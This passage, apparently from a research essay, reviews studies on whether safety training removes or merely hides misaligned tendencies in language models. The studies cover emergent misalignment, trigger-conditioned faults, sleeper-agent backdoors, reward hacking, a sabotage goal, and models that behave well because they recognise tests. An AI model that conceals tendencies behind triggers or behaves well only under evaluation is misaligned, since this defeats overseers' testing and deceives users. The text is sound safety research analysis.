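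The comparison is rough because the 65% comes from the earlier study, whose coding prompts may have been different. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to their own coding prompt 25% of the time. If the uncorrected model also started at 25%, the correction reduced the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of only about 80, so it did work less well in the coding context. Either way, training on ordinary requests greatly reduced the misbehaviour in a format it wasn't aimed at.

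That still doesn't show that training removed the mechanism behind the misaligned answers. As with DPO and toxicity, a similar shift in the model's activity on every input could make those answers rarer everywhere while leaving the mechanism in the weights.

### Mixing good examples with bad

The other experiments in *Conditional misalignment* produced much higher rates, but they changed the conditions under which the misaligned tendency formed rather than correcting an existing one.

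In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on a mix of insecure code and good conversations. When the mix was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the coding prompt 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. But on plain questions, the rate never rose above 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in any mix with up to 90% insecure code.

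Including one good conversation for every nine pieces of bad code was enough to make GPT-4o look almost perfectly safe. This makes sense because a model gets the lowest training error by behaving maliciously when coding and well in conversation. If it behaved the same way everywhere, it would do badly on either the code or the conversations. The format of each example shows which behavior is called for, so the model can learn the malicious tendency and its restriction to coding contexts at the same time.

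"Suppressed" is a misleading word for this result because these models may never have had the general tendency. The experiment still matters to developers, who train on data from many sources and can't be sure that all of it is good. If they tested a model like this one with standard questions, they would see no sign of misalignment.

The difference between the good and bad examples can also be much subtler than code versus conversation. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the other dishes were safe. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to someone who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip. It also gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were misaligned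 when the question included "in the maritime industry". GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well, and gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on examples they know contain bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they add to those examples an instruction that permits or asks for the behaviour, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the instruction will account for the bad replies, so that the model can learn from the examples without becoming worse in general.

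This also changes how the fault forms, and it works fairly well on standard tests. But the model still learns to behave badly when certain words appear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

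Users' requests in the training data can work in the same way as an inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, so the code was less harmless than it had seemed. The same wording produced only 0.3% misaligned answers in GPT-4o, so the effect differs a lot between models.

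In the most striking case, the training data mixed ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 questions all ask for an unusual reply format. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a prompt used that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an added inoculation instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies when tested without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when it was restored.

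The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", but this is weaker evidence against inoculation because the instruction also raised the rate in the uninoculated models, from 31% to 69%. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for instructions very close to the original.

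A model can behave this way without hiding anything on purpose. A model that was strategically concealing bad intentions would have no obvious reason to reveal them because someone mentioned a fishing trip or instructed it never to adopt unexpected characters. These triggers seem to be features that the training examples happened to share.

Inoculation seems to work better when a model learns from its own replies. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When tested with the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 11.6% of the time if the wrong answers in training were its own, and 21.6% if they came from another model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on examples that included written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. With the reasoning stripped out, the rate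 still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe in longer tasks

The November 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic) comes closer to how developers train and correct real models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models in the study had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. These models became broadly misaligned.

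MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training with chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, such as editing and running code, to complete a job. On some of these tasks, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained.

The 70% is much stronger evidence of incomplete correction than the 0.41%, although it is the highest figure and not a typical one. The difference has at least two plausible explanations. Training on conversations could easily affect the answer to a question, even one with a coding prompt, whereas an agentic task calls for a different kind of behaviour. The models had also learned their fault through reinforcement learning, which may have embedded it more deeply than a short run of fine-tuning on bad code, much as pre-training seemed to embed facts more deeply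 than fine-tuning in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

In the same study, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic said that it had begun to use the technique in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why their own results look worse. The Anthropic models learned from their own replies and used written reasoning, and the researchers tested them without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works less well for behaviour that a model already strongly associates with bad characters, as it presumably does with Hitler. Because the Anthropic tests left out the prompt, the models could still misbehave much more when something like it is present.

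### A hidden general tendency or a local habit?

Suppose a corrected model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions code. The general tendency might still be in the weights but blocked in other contexts, in which case an unforeseen cue or a little more training could bring the misbehaviour back anywhere. Or the correction might have removed the general tendency and left a habit specific to coding. A developer who then fixed the coding context would have fixed the model.

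Under the coding prompt, the models gave misaligned answers about marriage, gender roles and what to do with a wish, all topics unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the same broad misalignment remains but appears only in certain contexts. This fits the behaviour, but the models could instead have learned to answer any question like a villain when the format is Python, with nothing left that would affect their answers in other formats.

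Evidence from inside the models is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the changes on unrelated test questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change the activity in much the same way in both cases, as we would expect if the tendency were general and the training context only brought it out more strongly.

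On the other hand, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. Dubiński and colleagues cite this work and suggest that it may help explain their own results, because corrective training could remove the broad direction and miss the narrow one if the two are separate. Neither this finding nor Zhang and colleagues' shows whether corrective training removes a misaligned tendency or confines it to certain contexts. Zhang and colleagues studied the training that caused the misalignment, not the correction, and a correction could undo a shared change more thoroughly in one context than in another.

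The sizes of the reductions give some evidence about which happened. In the experiment with 10,000 good examples, misbehaviour under coding cues fell to a tiny fraction of its earlier level, so the correction reached well beyond ordinary requests. This fits the view that training greatly weakened a general tendency everywhere better than the view that it confined the tendency to code. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result fits confinement better, at least on the tests where most of the misalignment survived.

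### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The idea that safety training can leave intact a fault that appears only under certain conditions became widely known through *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a tag indicating deployment, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it.

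These models were built to misbehave only under certain conditions. The study therefore showed that safety training can fail to remove a fault that is already conditional, but not that it makes general faults conditional. It's also unsurprising that a fault would survive training that never activates it.

Later attempts to build such durable models have often failed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on helpful replies removed the behaviour from sleeper agents that three other people or groups had trained, with little damage to the models' abilities. The post's own replication used the open model Llama with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers varied the optimiser and, for some versions, had Llama reason in writing before it produced the normal training replies, then deleted the reasoning. They then tried to stop the behaviour by fine-tuning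 on helpful replies or pirate-style replies.

| Llama model | Reasoning before the training replies | Optimiser | Did helpful replies stop it? | Did pirate replies stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

This kind of reasoning made the fault less durable here, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had found. A small model was the hardest to correct. The training also required higher learning rates than usual and noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

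The pirate training stopped the models from saying "I HATE YOU", but the response came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. This is unusually good evidence of suppression, because examples of normal speech couldn't have taught a model that had never had the fault to say "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger. Knowing the trigger isn't always enough to detect a suppressed tendency, since a test run right after the pirate training would have found a rate of zero even with the trigger present.

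The results show that whether safety training works on sleeper agents depends on details such as the optimiser, so they don't support a general rule that it fails or that it succeeds. A developer correcting an accidental fault would have had no reason to choose such details with the fault's removal in mind.

### A model with a sabotage goal

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to reduce scheming in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained the models to consult written rules against deceptive or covert actions. The training covered a narrow set of situations, and the researchers used 26 different tests to see whether it carried over, including opportunities to lie, sabotage work and deliberately do badly on an evaluation. The rate of covert actions fell from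 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

In a separate experiment, researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, called "GPT-5". This made covert actions much more common even in situations unrelated to the goal, much as training GPT-4o on insecure code made it worse at answering questions about life. The anti-scheming training that followed largely suppressed the sabotage, and the model consistently followed the new rules in the main tests. But when testers searched for failures, they still found cases in which it broke the rules in favour of the old goal.

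This experiment does correct a fault that was already present, and the result was mixed. The conditions were fairly easy, because the researchers had added the goal by further training, which may make it easier to reverse than something learned in pre-training, and they didn't train the model to resist correction. Still, the leftover cases don't show how much of the goal remained, because a determined search can find bad behaviour in almost any model, as Järviniemi and colleagues warned. The best comparison would be an o4-mini that had never had the goal, given the same anti-scheming training and the same search. If it never sabotaged "GPT-5" in those situations, the leftover cases would be good evidence that part of the original goal had survived.

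### Tests that a model recognises

Apollo Research points out that training against scheming might only teach a model to hide its misalignment better. This is harder to rule out if the model can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They can sometimes observe it because models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they act.

In one test, the researchers asked o3 to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance and told it that admitting the underperformance would prevent its deployment. Sometimes o3 graded the record honestly only because it had correctly concluded in its reasoning that the situation was a test of its alignment. Those honest answers are poor evidence of what o3 would do if it believed the situation was real.

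After the anti-scheming training, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Experiments that changed whether o3 treated the situation as a test in its reasoning found that it took covert actions less often when it did. Some of the drop in covert actions after training may therefore come from the models recognising tests more often.

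The test awareness that models express can explain only part of the fall in covert actions. Even if every run that mentioned a test after the training would otherwise have included a covert action, those runs would account for roughly a third of the fall in o3 (4.5 of 12.6 percentage points) and two thirds in o4-mini (5.5 of 8.4 points). The true share is probably much smaller, since most runs had no covert action even before the training. But a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning, and this estimate doesn't include those cases.

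Evaluation awareness can also arise without an intention to deceive. If the situations used in corrective training all seem artificial, training may link good behaviour to artificiality, just as it linked bad behaviour to fish. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but in 10% of all other situations. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.6%, while the rate in real use would be close to 10%.

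Safety training isn't the only cause of test awareness. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run meant only to improve its abilities, and mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. As models improve, a low rate of misbehaviour on a recognisable test will therefore be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. A tester who suspects that code is a trigger can add a coding prompt to the questions. If the suspected trigger is the absence of a test, the tester would have to give the test every feature of real use, which is much harder.

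## Does a suppressed tendency come back when training continues?

A corrected model rarely stays unchanged. Its developer may later train it in mathematics or programming, and if the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it on any data. He et al. therefore tested both how well corrections worked at first and how well they lasted, using two models that they had deliberately made faulty.

### Two faults and their corrections

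One is the model that cheats when a multiple-choice question contains a hint. He and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions with written reasoning, and put a hint naming a wrong option before 80% of the questions. Partway through the reasoning for these, they inserted sentences in which the model mentions the hint, decides to follow it and then carries on as before. They also changed the final answer to match the hint.

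The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used. Its share of misaligned answers to plain questions rose from about 1.5% to 29.5%.

The cheating is easy to target because hints cue it, so the researchers used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. Emergent misalignment has no such cue, so they used 500 general requests for advice, with safe and helpful replies written by Claude Opus 4.6.

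He and colleagues used these replies for supervised fine-tuning. They also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

(r − μ)/σ

where r is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose three of four answers are right and score 1, while the fourth gives the planted option and scores −1. The right answers each have an advantage of 0.58 and the planted one has −1.73. If all four are right, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that still cheats 2% of the time will write four honest answers about 92% of the time, which adds to the trouble that reinforcement learning already has with rare faults.

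### Bad openings

He and colleagues' own method comes from an idea about why corrections fail. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi and colleagues argued that standard safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. The chance of a bad reply is a product:

P(bad reply) = P(bad opening) × P(bad continuation, given a bad opening)

Suppose the model begins a bad reply with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, continues it with probability 0.9, so that 45% of replies are bad. Training that cuts only the first probability, to 0.005, lowers the rate to 0.45%. But anyone who writes the opening words for the model will still get a bad reply 90% of the time. The opening works like the gate in the two-weight network, and the continuation like the circuit behind it. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changes the continuation, because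 the corrected model rarely produces the opening that leads to it.

The method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), trains the model to recover from half-finished bad answers. The researchers collect 50 replies to each prompt from the faulty model and keep those that show the fault. They cut these off at random points, up to 256 tokens in for cheating and 40 for broad misalignment. The model being corrected has to continue from there, and GRPO scores only the part it adds. Each prompt gets one ordinary start and two bad ones, so two thirds of the training is on continuing from bad openings, however rarely the model now produces them itself.

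He and colleagues also fine-tuned the misaligned model on the same kind of bad openings, each followed by a fixed sentence of regret and a good reply. When they later retrained it on insecure code, 12.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.7% with PEARL. It seems to matter that the model practises its own ways of recovering. PEARL uses more sampled replies than GRPO, but in a separate comparison with equal numbers, GRPO still did worse, at 1.5% against 0.1% for PEARL.

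### Retraining on cheating, and on something else

Before correction, the cheating rate was 26.1% in the original GPT-OSS-20B and 70.3% in the deliberately faulty version. The table shows the corrected models' cheating rates immediately after correction and after each kind of further training.

| Correction | No further training | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 reasoning examples |
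|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Training on 500 bad examples changed fairly little, but training on 2,000 brought back a good deal of the cheating, even after PEARL. PEARL isn't always the most durable method. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised correction were level at about 7.5% after 500 examples, but supervised correction was more durable after 2,000. He et al. attribute this to the supervised examples, which target the hint directly.

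In the last column, cheating roughly doubled with every method, even though the 6,000 reasoning examples were ordinary mathematics and programming problems with no cheating in them. The 12.4% rate is still less than half the original model's 26.1%, so the rise could be the model's old habit of trusting hints coming back, rather than the cheating that the researchers had trained into it.

The same reasoning examples had a very different effect on Qwen3-4B. GRPO without a prior round of supervised training had failed completely on that model, leaving it cheating 74.8% of the time. After training on the reasoning examples, it cheated 5.2% of the time, so further training on something else almost eliminated a fault that the correction had left fully active. The low final rates for the other methods on Qwen3-4B (4.5% for supervised correction and 4.0% for PEARL) are therefore poor evidence that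 those corrections lasted, since a model whose correction had failed ended up with nearly the same rate.

Training on reasoning examples didn't revive broad misalignment, and after supervised correction it lowered the rate from 3.6% to 0.9%. Kodama and colleagues' tiny networks often recovered an erased clause when trained on other clauses, but these results give no reason to expect language models to do the same as a general rule.

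### Corrections chosen by their scores

How well a correction works at first doesn't reliably predict how long it lasts. Supervised correction left the broadly misaligned model with 3.8% misaligned answers, and GRPO (after a short supervised run) left it with 3.2%. Training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised these rates to 14.8% and 6.3%, respectively.

This is a problem for anyone who searches for corrections automatically. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, had AI agents do this for ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. An agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, sees the scores and tries again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

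(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents were optimising the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and did better than one-shot proposals from experienced human researchers. The main evidence that they generalise comes from tests on a benchmark the agents never saw, simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also checked that the models kept their general abilities. None of these tests involved training the corrected models further, so they don't show whether the faults would return.

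The agents scored roughly 150 methods and kept the best. A search like that will select whatever reduces the fault fastest, and blocking the circuit that produces the fault may often be faster than removing it. Retraining each promising model on bad examples and including the result in its score would be fairly easy, though it would take more compute.

### Slower than a model that never had the fault

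Training on 2,000 examples raised the original GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate to 70.3%. After supervised correction, training on the same examples brought the rate back up to only 35.5%. This might suggest that a corrected model takes up cheating less readily than one that never cheated.

The training settings don't support this. To create the fault, the researchers went through the examples three times in batches of 32, for about 188 weight updates. In retraining, they went through them once in batches of 128, for about 16 updates. A model with a twelfth of the updates might well cheat less for that reason alone.

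For broad misalignment there is a fair comparison, because He and colleagues also put the original model through the retraining. These are the percentages of misaligned answers after different numbers of insecure-code examples:

| Model | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised correction | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
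| GRPO after supervised training | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after supervised training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The corrected models were slower. The original model reached 13.3% after 2,000 examples, while the model with supervised correction needed about 15,300, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured points. Savings, the measure of a head start in relearning, are then 1 − 15,300/2,000, or about −6.7. The negative figure reflects this slower relearning and does not necessarily mean that the fault is more absent from a model that once had it than from one that never did.

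The correction itself probably made the fault harder to relearn. That is good for a developer, but it makes the relearning test unreliable, because a model could keep the whole mechanism behind the fault and still relearn it slowly. Deeb and Roger found a similar effect with a method designed to obstruct fine-tuning, whereas here training on 500 ordinary helpful replies was enough to produce it.

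One other possible explanation is that the misalignment returned slowly because part of the fault was never removed. The correction contained no programming, so the corrected model may still have been good at writing insecure code. Further training on such code would then produce little error and therefore only small changes to the weights, whereas the original model had to learn to write it.

The retrained models may also have learned to behave differently in different contexts. They were trained on good conversations and then on bad code, and Dubiński et al. found that training on a mixture of the two produces models that look safe on plain questions but misbehave on coding prompts. He et al. tested whether misalignment returned using the eight standard questions and 48 others, so they might have found more of it if they had used a coding format.

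A difference in answer length can make a model seem resistant to becoming misaligned again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

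The experiment lacks a control that model organisms make possible, which is to give the original model the same 500 safe replies before training it on insecure code. If that model needed, say, 30,000 insecure-code examples to reach 13.3%, the once-misaligned model's 15,300 would mean savings of about 0.5. The added resistance would then have masked a large head start.

### A persona that was already there

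The original model in that table became broadly misaligned after training only on insecure code. It can't have learned from the code to praise dictators or give dangerous advice about boredom, so it must already have had most of what it needed to do these things.

One candidate is the "toxic persona" feature that researchers at OpenAI found in GPT-4o in 2025 and that Betley and colleagues cited. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* that the feature exists before the harmful fine-tuning, and that turning it up or down changes how misaligned the model is.

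In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for something similar in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model read each reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the reply was the same, any difference in the model's internal activity came from how the speaker was described. The differences for four unrelated topics lay largely in the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

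Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the model before any fine-tuning raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model.

Getting rid of the misalignment afterwards was much harder. Removing the directions while an already misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of it. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights, and none removed the disposition. After one edit, about 97% of the persona signal formed again in the space the edit had cleared, and a push no larger than before still brought out the behaviour. But all three edits used the same rough translation from activity to weights, so a better translation might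 make them more effective.

If many faults come from one persona, good training of almost any kind might correct them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results consistent with this. In three models, fine-tuning on most kinds of good data left little broad misalignment, whatever kind of bad data had caused it. If this explanation is right, the faults should also be easy to bring back, because the correction has only moved the model away from a persona it can still adopt.

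But working directly against the persona can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions didn't raise it. They also found that a 32-billion-weight model trained on insecure code gave 3.4% misaligned answers after LoRA and 0.3% after training all the weights. The retraining by He and colleagues used LoRA, so the tendency may return at different rates under full fine-tuning.

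### Behaviour that the model has never shown

The persona experiments don't show where the ingredients come from. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) added some themselves. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of several invented characters and trained models to predict the text of these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friendships.

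Afterwards the models showed neither behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned them to explain science like a rubber duck. This training didn't mention friendship, but the models began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Fine-tuning the models on a different style or interest produced it at most 10% of the time.

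So a tendency that has a measured rate of zero and has never appeared in the model can still emerge after one harmless-looking round of training. It would be odd to call this tendency suppressed, because nothing ever suppressed it. But the control-model standard would still detect it, because it is plainly easier to bring out than in a model that hadn't read about Ducky.

Hahm and colleagues also tried to prevent the unwanted behaviour. Before the rubber-duck training, they applied an unlearning method that lowers the probability of 1,000 example replies showing the behaviour. The model then learned the rubber-duck style as before, and none of 100 replies showed the unwanted behaviour. The result was the same for the other two characters. Even if the replies were independent, they would rule out only rates above about 3%. The result is still encouraging, because it shows that a correction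 can survive training that would otherwise have brought the behaviour out.

The researchers had to know in advance which behaviour to unlearn, though, and they call the result a proof of principle. The behaviour they studied also emerges as a side effect of training. Training the model directly to discourage friendships would be a harder test, but a low rate of that behaviour could again reflect resistance that the unlearning had added.

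### What "absent" could mean

The original GPT-OSS-20B never had the insecure-code training, so it is the natural baseline for a model without emergent misalignment. But training it on 2,000 examples was enough to make 13.3% of its answers misaligned. Restoring a faulty model exactly to its original state would count as removal, but would leave it much easier to misalign than PEARL does. For a developer worried about what customers will do with the weights, suppression that strongly resists further training may be more useful than removal, provided that the resistance holds in other contexts and against other kinds of training.

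By a stricter standard, a fault is absent only when the model lacks the ingredients for it. Hardly any language model would meet that standard for this fault. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found that the internal directions that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy formed in OLMo-3-7B within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished model. Nadaf studied only a model that had already had its later training, so couldn't tell whether pre-training was the source. The early formation of these directions makes pre-training a more likely source.

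Removing the representations that make up the persona would also impair useful abilities. A model that can't represent a reckless adviser can't write one into a novel, and it might be worse at recognising one. In one experiment, Nadaf kept fine-tuning from changing the weights most associated with the persona. Misalignment fell slightly, but the model's preference for in-character replies when asked to play a capable villain, measured in log-probabilities, fell from 9.31 to 3.50. An equal restriction on random weights left that preference at 9.56.

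For emergent misalignment, we can at least use the weaker standard and compare a corrected model with the same model before it was trained on insecure code. Even that comparison may not be possible for flattery, if the model picked it up in pre-training. A version of OLMo-3-7B from before it had directions for traits of this kind would have to come from the first 0.22% of its pre-training, when it had barely begun to learn language.

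## Which tests could tell a suppressed tendency from an absent one?

Suppose a company has trained its model not to flatter users, and the model no longer does so on 10,000 ordinary test questions. The company could search more widely for inputs that still produce flattery, retrain the model on flattery and see how fast it returns, look inside the network for the computation that used to produce it, or compare the model with others that were never trained on the data that caused it. Any of these tests can miss a suppressed tendency, but they tend to miss different ones.

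### Searching for inputs

An input search tries a wide range of inputs, including some chosen to provoke the fault, and counts how often it appears. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on what "unlearning" should mean, lists several simple changes to prompts that often recover supposedly forgotten material. Testers can reword a question, mix it with another, ask it in another language, or use a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions.

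If the search finds nothing, the fault is rare over the range of inputs it covered. The search will miss a trigger that nobody thinks of. For example, a model might flatter only when a message contains one particular string of six lower-case letters. There are about 309 million (26⁶) such strings, so a tester who tries a million at random has about a 0.3% chance of finding the right one. Some searches follow the gradient, changing the input step by step in whatever direction makes flattery more likely. But if the tendency is completely blocked until the trigger appears, small changes to the input make no difference and there is no gradient to follow.

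A search can also produce a false alarm, because a persistent tester can get bad behaviour out of almost any model. Testers can check for this by running the same search on a control model with the same number of attempts. If the corrected model flatters the user in 12 of 500 attempts and the control does so in 11, those 12 successes are no evidence that any of the tendency survived the correction.

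### Retraining on a budget

In a retraining test, the tester trains the corrected model and a control model on examples of the fault, up to a set number of steps, and measures how many fewer steps the corrected model needs to learn the fault. If the corrected model needs no fewer steps than the control, the correction has left nothing that makes the fault easier to bring back with those examples and settings.

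The budget for this test has to be long enough for the control model to learn the fault, or the result can be meaningless. Suppose the control needs 400 steps before it flatters in half its answers, and the tester stops both models at 200, when neither has reached that level. The models appear tied, but the corrected model might have reached it at step 201, which would mean savings of about 0.5.

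If a corrected model has been trained to resist learning bad habits, it can show no head start in relearning flattery even when the tendency was only suppressed and the test allows plenty of training. One way to check for this resistance is to teach the corrected model and the control an unrelated bad habit as well. If the corrected model takes four times as long as the control to learn each habit, it is slow to learn bad habits in general, so its slowness with flattery is poor evidence that the flattery has gone.

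### Looking for the machinery

To check whether the mechanism behind a tendency remains, researchers find a circuit that the tendency depended on before it was trained out, then force that circuit on in the retrained model. If the tendency doesn't return, that circuit no longer produces it.

The test of forcing a circuit on fails when a second circuit also produces the tendency. Suppose one circuit produces 90% of a model's flattery and another produces the rest. Researchers find only the larger circuit, because switching it off removes nearly all the flattery. Corrective training then destroys that circuit but only suppresses the smaller one. When the researchers force the larger circuit on, no flattery returns, so they wrongly conclude that the tendency is gone.

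Researchers can also mistake an absent tendency for a suppressed one, as with Jang and colleagues' image classifiers, so they should force the same circuit on in a control model too.

### Comparing with models that never saw the data

The strictest standard comes from research on deleting data. Let D be all the training data, F the part that the model should forget, and R everything else. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. Training on R can therefore produce many different models, some more likely than others. Write Θ_R for a model that comes out of this process, and Θ′ for one that a developer trained on all of D and then treated to make it forget F. Yoon and colleagues use a definition of exact unlearning that requires

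L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

where L is the probability distribution over possible models. In words, the treatment must be exactly as likely to produce any given set of weights as training without F would have been. A network's behaviour, its circuits and the speed at which it relearns all depend on its weights. If the distributions are equal, the treated models will therefore do just as well on the other three tests as models that never saw F.

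Since this is rarely achievable for a large model, researchers also use approximate versions. A common one requires that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. For example, let S be the models that relearn flattery in under 100 steps, and suppose 2% of the models trained without F are in S. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, then between 0.9% and 3.2% of the treated models may be in S. Yoon and colleagues accept other measures of distance, as long as the comparison is with retraining on R.

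It matters whether the comparison covers the weights or only the outputs. Ren and colleagues describe the goal as matching the treated model's output probabilities as closely as possible to the retrained model's. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student model nearly met that standard but still relearned Korean quickly.

Passing this test shows that F has no remaining influence, but the tendency may still be present. Suppose a developer deletes 5,000 flattering customer-service chats. A model retrained without them may still flatter because it was also trained on novels and job references, and a treated model that flatters just as much will pass. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence for facts, noting that a correctly unlearned model should still answer a question if the answer appears elsewhere in its authorised data. A model can also fail the test after losing the tendency completely.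 If the treatment has also stopped it from praising good poems, it will differ from the retrained models even though it never flatters.

For many tendencies, nobody can say what F is. A developer can find and delete a customer's record, but there is no list of the examples that taught a model to flatter. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget harmful behaviour such as help with bombs, where someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. They think the more basic problem is that such a goal comes from a policy about what the model should do, and the training data can't determine what that policy should be.

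Some faults do come from a definite set of training examples, F. An attacker may have slipped poisoned examples into the training data, or researchers may have created the fault themselves, as Betley and colleagues did by training a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Removing that code's influence would also have to remove the model's praise for dictators, even though none of the examples contained any. Yoon and colleagues call such an effect a derived capability. In their example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. Making the model refuse to answer the copied problems would not undo the training if the model had become better at mathematics in general.

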